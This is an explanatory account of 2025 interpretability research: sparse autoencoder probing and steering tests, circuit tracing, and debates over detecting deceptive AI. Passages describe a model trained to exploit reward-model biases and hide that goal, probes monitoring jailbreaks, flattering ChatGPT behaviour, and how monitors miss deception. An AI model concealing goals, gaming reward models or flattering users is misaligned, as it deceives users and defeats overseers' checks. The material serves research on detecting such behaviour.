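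The clearest reversal concerned longer texts. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones on one dataset when they used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and Engels found that this change raised the share on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the autoencoder probe was now using every token while the baseline still used only the last. They gave the baseline the same opportunity with a probe that learns two directions, *q* and *v*, and scores a text as

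$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. The direction *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* measures how strongly the token indicates the concept. With this baseline available, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The team also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the latest being Matryoshka. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on lowering reconstruction error had made little difference to probing.

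Kantamneni and colleagues did not present this as a judgment of the whole method. They pointed out that even a perfect list of a model's features might give a probe only a small advantage, and that someone might still find a better way to build autoencoder probes. But they showed that beating a weak baseline is little evidence that a method is useful. A newcomer with a few weeks for a project can easily stop before building a strong baseline.

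### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues said that they and much of the field had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders without knowing how well the method worked. They reasoned that if it was ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, it should already help with some useful task. They chose to test it on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task that other people cared about and that they expected autoencoders to do well on.

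They took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. They also put some harmful requests inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in the request, so that the prompt looked harmful but wasn't. They labelled harmful prompts as harmful whether or not the model refused them. The training set had 4,046 examples. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850, which came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training.

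An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The second score means that it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one of every 1,000 pairs, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Nanda had been lukewarm about linear probes in 2023, but he and his team now wrote that probes could immediately be used to monitor advanced models with little compute.

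A probe that used only the best single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the probe fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the out-of-distribution set.

The team had trained its published autoencoders on general text rather than a chat model's conversations, and suspected that this put them at a disadvantage. It tried both training new autoencoders on chat data from scratch and fine-tuning the old ones, which meant continuing their training on that data. The two approaches worked about equally well, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

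To measure what the autoencoders had discarded, the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set, where the probe now misranked about one pair in 20. With fine-tuned autoencoders, the drop was 0.039. The discarded information therefore mattered little for familiar prompts but a good deal for unfamiliar ones, which a monitor most needs to handle.

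### Why the prediction failed

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite result on unfamiliar prompts. They distinguished three things a probe can learn from its training data: noise, which is specific to individual examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout one kind of data but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe had enough data to avoid learning the noise. The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would rely on those rather than on spurious correlations.

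They offered four explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have trouble with it. The model may contain the basic concepts, but the autoencoder may learn distorted versions of them. The autoencoder may also lack latents for some of the concepts, leaving only rough substitutes for the probe to use. Or its latents may capture spurious correlations as clearly as the true signal, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the signal.

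The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better training might fix distorted or missing latents. If harmful intent is not made of a few concepts, researchers would have to accept that autoencoders don't supply some of the concepts they most want. The last explanation suggests removing the spurious latents by hand, but the team had in effect already done this. An early version of its probe relied on a latent for question marks, because all the questions in the data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. Correcting the data also helped the linear probe, so the comparison may understate how useful the autoencoder was.

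Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He expected that a sparse probe might not beat an ordinary one even if the autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classifiers rather than autoencoders. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents the probe may use after reading their labels. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap meant the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of them or because the autoencoders were bad.

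Smith and colleagues largely accepted Marks's point, writing that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win. But his objection does not apply to the experiment on rebuilt activations. The probe in that experiment could use every direction and had no limit on the number of concepts, and it still did worse, so the autoencoders had lost relevant information.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that a model might have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical. A latent for that concept would predict people's labels less well but describe the model more accurately. The commenter proposed testing how well latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would better test whether latents describe the model, but someone who wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept.

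Marks also thought that some of these results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. Someone who uses a linear probe only to classify prompts doesn't examine what its direction means, so when the probe outperforms a sparse autoencoder, understanding the model has added nothing. This made a student's choice harder than switching from one interpretability tool to another.

### Steering and removing knowledge

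Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, the main test of steering, in January 2025. Most of them worked at Stanford, and none took part in DeepMind's project. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to match it. A language model wrote training and test texts for each concept.

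To test steering, the team gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept until the text becomes incoherent. The team tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

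The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
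|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Telling the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as turning up the concept's latent. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But difference in means also did better than the autoencoders, and like them it steers by adding a direction to the activations, one that takes almost no computing to find. The linear probe was strong at detection but steered worse than both difference in means and the autoencoders, so no single simple method was best at both tasks.

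Wu and colleagues blamed part of the result on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. When the team used labelled examples to choose the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which means many of the original labels must have pointed to the wrong latent. Even then, the autoencoder only roughly matched a classifier that counts words, and its steering did not improve.

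A few months earlier, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) had tested another use of sparse autoencoders in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, also a MATS project. They tried unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and kept only those that a small Gemma model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, to exclude lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for the older of the two models they tested.

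The researchers looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology and rarely on general text. Setting such a latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so they had to force it to a large negative value whenever it became active. For example, setting a latent for natural selection and adaptation to zero didn't change the model's answer, but setting it to about −20 made the model almost certain of a wrong answer, with little harm to its other abilities.

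The method ran into problems when the researchers changed many latents at once to cover more of the subject. They compared this with an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The autoencoder method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to do less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that the autoencoder method's side effects were similar or larger overall and that it would need a large change to succeed.

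Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the latents' meanings mattered. They waited for a biology latent to become active and then pushed the model along the direction of a random latent instead. On Gemma 2 2B this worked much worse than using the biology latent's own direction, as they had hoped. On the older model it worked about as well, which suggests that the method there had mostly been disrupting the model whenever biology came up. The later paper *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) disputes the overall result.

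These tests agreed, but they were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's study, and Arthur Conmy worked on both DeepMind's study and the unlearning test. All four teams relied heavily on Gemma Scope, so a weakness in it would have affected all of their work, although Kantamneni and Engels repeated their main results on a Llama model. However, the three DeepMind researchers had helped build Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed.

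### Better ways to choose latents

The steering result was the first to change. In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. People usually label a latent by the texts that activate it, but turning up a latent that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write that word. The team gave each latent an output score by turning it up while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely the words associated with the latent's direction became. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few also responded to the same words in the input.

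The team then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores. With the strictest filter, the steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original paper. The layer 31 result beat every other method that changes activations along a direction. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

The filter improved the scores, but by less than the apparent threefold gain. When Arad and colleagues ran the test without the filter, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model's scoring was unstable. The filter therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. It also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the other methods were tested on every concept on the list.

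Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, worked on the labels instead. They matched latents to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best 50 matches for each site and layer. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, steering did about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but still worse than prompting. They called their paper a partial rebuttal. They also described steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

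Other researchers were still working on how to choose latents in the second half of 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the steering strength a latent needs can be partly predicted from how crowded its direction is with similar latents. So the original AxBench scores understated what autoencoders can do. But the best results need labelled data or extra tests on each latent, and the method had appealed to people because it needed neither.

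### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In June 2025, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, proposed a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a known concept, and labelled examples or a plain instruction will usually be enough to handle it. In other work, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline but have no list of candidates to test.

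To answer that question, the researcher can train an autoencoder on numerical representations of many headlines, find the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. In an earlier study by the same team, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and people rated them more helpful. The other main example came from Anthropic, whose researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on its activations.

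Peng and colleagues give a good reason why faulty latents matter less here. Once a latent has suggested that surprise attracts readers, the researcher can mark which headlines express surprise and test the idea without using the latent again. A latent that misses a third of such headlines can still suggest the right idea, whereas a monitor with the same miss rate would let a third of harmful requests through. The same goes for absorption, which makes latents miss cases they should catch.

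DeepMind's question-mark latent fits this account, since nobody on the team had thought to look for question marks. The faults that Kantamneni and Engels found in their datasets fit it too. But they also found those faults with ordinary probes, so discovery methods need to be compared with strong baselines as much as detection methods do. Marks acknowledged a similar surprise in an auditing game at Anthropic, where searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues base much of their argument on their own earlier study, and they concede that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts.

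The distinction preserves part of the original promise for AI safety, because an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model could use latents to get ideas. But Olah hoped to rule things out, which requires a complete list of features, and a tool that misses some can't supply one. Marks, who had never counted on such a list, agreed that people who had been relying on one probably had "a big update to make".

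### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research to understand and improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This had been one of the team's main goals a year earlier. They planned instead to study how models change during training, models that researchers train to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They would still use SAEs as one tool among others.

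They thought sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, though they did not think the method was useless or that nobody should work on it. Because the hope of a transformation had been the best justification for so much work, they speculated that the field was "over-invested", or "somewhat over invested", as they put it elsewhere in the post.

They called their own probing results disheartening, but not enough to make them change course. They also cited the tests by Kantamneni, Wu and Farrell, and flaws that others had found in the method. They thought the few clear successes were narrow. In one, autoencoders had worked well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), but that is a simple concept that probably has its own latent. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, good uses should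 not be so hard to find. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well people had chosen the tasks, and Marks thought they had often chosen badly.

The post still recommended projects on sparse autoencoders. It advised researchers to stop competing for lower reconstruction error and instead take one known flaw, work out its cause, and check that a proposed fix removes it. It praised Matryoshka autoencoders as an example and called for ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with less compute. The team said it might return to sparse autoencoders if someone made real progress on the main problems.

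These qualifications were easy to miss or leave out. Within days, Nanda told Marks that he had not changed his mind "solely" because of the probing experiment, and that it was awkward to announce an overall judgement alongside one of the many results behind it. The moderators of the forum LessWrong, who chose the post for special attention, thought it was well calibrated about how far its conclusions went. Peng and colleagues later wrote that the team had decided to "deprioritize research into SAEs" in response to the two papers by Kantamneni, Wu and their co-authors. Their summary omits the words "fundamental" and "for the moment", as well as the team's own experiment and its advice on what to work on next.

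## The 2027 goal and the replies to it, spring 2025

On 24 April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which asked scientists to join the field. He argued that AI was becoming too powerful to use without understanding it, and that recent breakthroughs gave researchers a real chance of understanding it in time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stepped back from basic research on sparse autoencoders about a month earlier, but Amodei did not mention its results.

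### Two forecasts in one essay

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or some time between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

The 2027 date is a company's target for its own work. The later date is Amodei's personal forecast for the whole field if progress continues on its current path. The MRI he described would be a check-up with a high chance of finding many kinds of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie, a desire for power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan the model, correct it with further training and scan it again.

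He was much vaguer about the goal for 2027, and did not say which problems count or how Anthropic would know what share of them it was detecting. Researchers can plant 100 faults in test models and count how many they find, but nobody knows how many faults a new model has.

Amodei also thought that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the "MRI" for AI models that he envisioned. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He supported export controls on chips to China partly because a lead of a year or two over China might give interpretability time to catch up.

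News headlines merged the two forecasts. TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027* began by stating the goal correctly, but its headline replaced detecting problems with opening the black box. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) made the same change. The full headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* gave 2027 as the date for understanding AI models, pairing the earlier date with the brain scan, Amodei's image for the later forecast. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) separated the forecasts in the article itself, reporting that brain scans could take five to ten years.

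Detecting a problem in a model is much easier than understanding how the model works. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but it did not show how the model worked. Anthropic could therefore meet its 2027 goal while still not understanding most of how its models work. A newcomer who knew only the headlines, however, could easily expect the field to finish its work within two years.

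### The appeal to newcomers

Amodei's main safety argument was the one Nanda had made in 2023, that people cannot rely on what a deceptive model tells them. He compared questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. He wanted interpretability to provide an independent check, so he advised companies to be very hesitant about training models on its results. Machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training for the same reason, since a good score on data a model has trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on new data.

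He admitted that all this was still some way from practical use. Even if researchers knew every concept and mechanism in a model, he wrote, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

He nevertheless thought it was "an ideal time to join the field", because Anthropic's latest results had opened up many lines of research at once. He said the field needed many more academics and independent researchers, and that it suited them because it feels like basic science and much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. He appealed especially to neuroscientists, who can collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains and might apply some of what they learn to neuroscience. He also advertised jobs at Anthropic and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, warning competitors that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial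 advantage from it.

In a footnote, Amodei complained of "cultural resistance" in universities. He had heard that organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for reasons that seemed to be pretexts, though he qualified this with "if true".

His claim about cost was right for sparse autoencoders on small models, as two years of student projects had shown. It was less true of the new results he gave as the reason to join, because Anthropic had obtained them from its own private model. That spring, one independent researcher wrote in a forum discussion of "desperately" wishing for access to the new method. On 29 May, five weeks after the essay, Anthropic (2025) released a version for open models. Participants in its fellowship programme had led the project with Decode Research, and anyone could use the tool in a browser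 through Neuronpedia.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum later that year, Strad, a newcomer who had recently graduated and was working in tech, found the essay very persuasive and repeated its point that independent researchers could do meaningful work without much computing power. Strad proposed more outreach to bring people in, and saw start-ups as evidence that interpretability could lead to a job outside academia. The post does not mention that simpler methods had beaten sparse autoencoders.

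### Tracing the steps from Dallas to Austin

Amodei wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Part of his evidence was an older claim, that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure counted every latent in Anthropic's largest autoencoder, including the many that researchers had never seen activate. He also acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

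He relied mostly on two newer results. One was circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published on 27 March and Kahn (2025) had covered for Fortune in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. A sparse autoencoder can suggest which concepts are active in a model, but not how they lead to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

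Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a set of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The team trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million latents, only a few of them active at once. To study a prompt, the researchers copied the attention patterns from the real model and added the transcoder's errors back as unexplained terms. With both held fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors, so the researchers could calculate each contribution. They drew the contributions as links in a network, called an attribution graph, then removed the weak links and manually grouped latents with similar meanings.

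Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker, direct link from Dallas to Austin also explained part of the answer.

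An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the team tested the graph's predictions on the model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step account, because if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the intermediate state should not have produced Sacramento.

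Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were the successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Amodei used the Dallas example and said that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, but he did not give the success rate.

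For safety, the important figure is how often the method would miss a serious problem. Lindsey and colleagues thought there was a "very significant likelihood" that it would, and that finding nothing should therefore reassure people only slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and that a method catches 25% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 7.7%. A method that caught 90% of flaws would lower it to 1.1%. The difference illustrates how much the tools had to improve for Anthropic to reach its goal.

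In March, Smith and colleagues had already extended their doubts about sparse autoencoders to transcoders.

### The auditing game

The other new result Amodei described was an exercise in which one group planted a flaw in a model and other groups tried to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues had run it at Anthropic. The flaw was a goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which are programs that stand in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training.

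The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional study of such biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team then trained the model to act on some of the biases, such as the one for chocolate, but left out others, such as the one for extra verses. The model still became more likely to add the verses, so it had apparently learned the general goal of pleasing reward models. The team also penalised it for mentioning the biases, which taught it to keep the goal secret.

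Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, as an outside customer could, and it failed. Amodei wrote that multiple teams had succeeded and that some had made good use of interpretability tools. This was accurate, but he left out the fourth team's failure and its more limited access. His summary could easily mislead readers. Strad, for example, described a contest between teams with and without interpretability tools, and believed that the tools had made the difference.

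Critics objected that the training data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited, so an auditor could find them with a search and never look inside the model. Marks largely accepted this and concluded that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than he had thought.

The fourth team's failure doesn't show that access to the weights was decisive either, because that team also lacked the training data. A developer auditing its own model would normally have both, so the other three teams' conditions were realistic in that respect. But if a model picked up a harmful goal by accident, there might be no document describing it. Anthropic researchers later used a newer method to build automated auditors that could find the audited model's goal without the training data.

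Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model with circuit tracing, though they already knew what goal had been planted in it. They found a latent for the biases that was active in all 100 of the short chats tested. When they removed the chat formatting from the same text, it was active in only one. Suppressing the group of latents connected with the biases cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. These latents also had some influence on the chocolate recipes, but most of that habit depended on other parts of the model.

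### Nanda gives up on near-certainty

In May, Neel Nanda, who had drawn many newcomers into interpretability, wrote that he no longer believed one of the main arguments for it. The argument was that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he wrote that people who reasoned this way held behavioural tests to a strict standard but forgot to apply the same standard to interpretability.

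Nanda first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading Amodei's essay, he found that it did not explicitly say this, and he added a correction and an apology. Amodei had written that interpretability was not the only way to reduce risk, and that companies do test for deception by interacting with their models. Nanda stood by the rest of his argument, which he also directed at his own earlier views.

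He defined high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect current kinds of research, whether on models' internals or only on their behaviour, to achieve this for superintelligent systems. His reasons included the known faults of sparse autoencoders and the lack of any true account of a model to check the autoencoders' results against. Models also seem to contain a "long tail" of special rules and half-learned habits alongside their tidier parts, and a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

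He stressed how hard it is to prove a negative. Researchers would learn a lot from finding signs of deception but little from finding none, because they might have missed some. He asked whether understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. He did not expect the kind of guarantee Olah had hoped for in 2023.

Nanda still wanted people to work on interpretability, as one of several imperfect defences. Suppose a probe misses one dangerous case in five, and so does a language model that reads the suspect model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Both will miss only one case in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second check adds nothing if they always fail on the same cases. So interpretability can be useful without being the most accurate method, as long as it fails on different cases. He also thought it could suggest explanations for strange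 behaviour that researchers could then check in other ways, and help them make a model believe that nobody was testing it.

Nanda and Amodei disagreed less than the title of the post suggests. A tool that found 80% of a model's problems would arguably meet Anthropic's goal for 2027 but fall far short of Nanda's standard. They differed more over the MRI, since Amodei expected reliable diagnosis of "even very advanced AI" within ten years. Nanda was not certain of his own forecast, saying he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

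One reply to the post is relevant to Amodei's appeal to neuroscientists. A commenter with experience in neuroscience wrote that many people in interpretability seem to think neuroscience would be solved if researchers could easily record and alter every neuron. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the deepest difficulties were the same in both fields and that easier experiments would not remove them. The commenter thought interpretability had more to learn from the failures of neuroscience than from its successes.

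Another commenter suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where deception might be hiding. Someone replied that existing explanations covered about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Another concern was that a latent's exact strength might carry hidden information, even if people understood its general meaning.

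A third commenter made a good case for looking inside models. Companies train their chatbots heavily to seem friendly, while researchers who build flawed models for experiments put much less effort into making them sound harmless. Tests that rely on a model's answers may therefore work better in experiments than on real products. Nanda agreed in principle but said he had taken this training into account when choosing his suggestions for testing behaviour.

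### The case for giving up on mechanisms

On 15 May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went much further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They thought the field should get fewer resources and that plans for AI safety should assume interpretability will fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and had criticised interpretability for years.

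Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that a language model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by studying their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule of air. People often cannot explain why they chose one parking space over another, and the two writers saw no reason to assume that a model's reasoning follows steps people could grasp.

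They also argued that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same work.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then listed methods that had caused excitement and later disappointed, and called the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". Images that seemed to show which parts of a picture a vision model relied on barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model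 that handled one task, but its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The latest method on the list was sparse autoencoders.

DeepMind's test on rebuilt activations supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases, since the lost information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Their argument about size is weaker against Amodei's goal than against the hope of understanding a whole model, because an auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying does not need an explanation of everything else it does. The Dallas example also shows that a model's reasoning sometimes follows steps that people can grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott discussed neither circuit tracing nor the auditing game, although both had appeared two months earlier and Amodei had based his optimism on them.

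They also exaggerated DeepMind's decision, much as the headlines had exaggerated Amodei's goal. The newsletter version of their article opened by saying that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the article, said only that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which is much closer to the truth. A student who read the newsletter would have thought that one of the field's largest teams had abandoned it.

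Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended replacing the study of mechanisms with representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. Researchers look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, then measure or adjust it, without asking how the parts of the model produce it. This is close to using linear probes and steering, so the tests of early 2025, in which simple directions often beat sparse autoencoders, support it. But researchers have to decide which trait to look for. Lindsey and colleagues had already granted that such methods are useful for testing an idea about a model, but argued that coming up with the right idea is often the hardest part and expected it to become harder as models improved.

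Nanda thought his criticism applied to representation engineering too. When a commenter pointed to a probe that had detected deception with 95–99% accuracy, he replied that he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from a new generation of models.

### Goodfire's optimism

Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, made the opposite case later in 2025. Its business depends on interpretability being useful. Anthropic had invested in the company, and according to Strad this was Anthropic's first investment in a start-up. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, agreed with Amodei about the race and argued that researchers could win it.

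Ho accepted that models are complex systems but drew a different lesson from biology. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things despite imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can see every number in a model and repeat any experiment as often as their resources allow. He also thought models were more orderly than their size suggests. Goodfire had found that the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reveals where a species belongs on the tree of life. Other researchers had found that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation.

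These are striking examples of order, but Goodfire could check its result against the tree of life, which biologists already knew. As Ho pointed out, that makes such models good for testing new tools. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such reference, and the commenter with experience in neuroscience had already questioned whether better access would be enough.

Ho was more specific than Amodei about how the tools might help a company. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to an absurd degree. The company's expert testers felt before the release that something was off but could not say exactly what. Ho thought that good interpretability tools might have helped them trace that feeling to a particular change in the model. Nobody had shown that existing tools could do this, and he presented such tools as something to build.

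Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, and he saw this as a reason for hope. Other areas of AI had advanced quickly once many people joined them, and he thought it would be a waste to give up on interpretability when so few had seriously tried. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, had concluded that more than a decade of talent and millions of dollars had produced almost nothing. Ho acknowledged that success was not guaranteed and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour could ever be explained. In October 2025, Goodfire announced its own fellowship programme for interpretability research.

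## How advice to newcomers was rewritten in 2025

In early September 2025, Neel Nanda published a new guide for aspiring interpretability researchers. He had mentored about 50 researchers by then, and many others had started with his earlier guides. In March his team at Google DeepMind had stepped back from basic research on sparse autoencoders, and in May he had written that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. In the new guide, he explained what both developments meant for beginners choosing projects.

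### What beginners still had to learn

Nanda wanted beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. He thought academics were especially likely to read papers for months before writing any code. He listed four essential techniques: linear probes, sparse autoencoders, looking up the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or latent, and activation patching.

Activation patching locates the part of a model that holds a piece of information. Suppose a model correctly answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball and Babe Ruth plays baseball. A researcher records the model's activations on the Jordan question, then copies the activations from one part of the model into a run on the Ruth question. If the answer changes to basketball, that part carried the relevant information.

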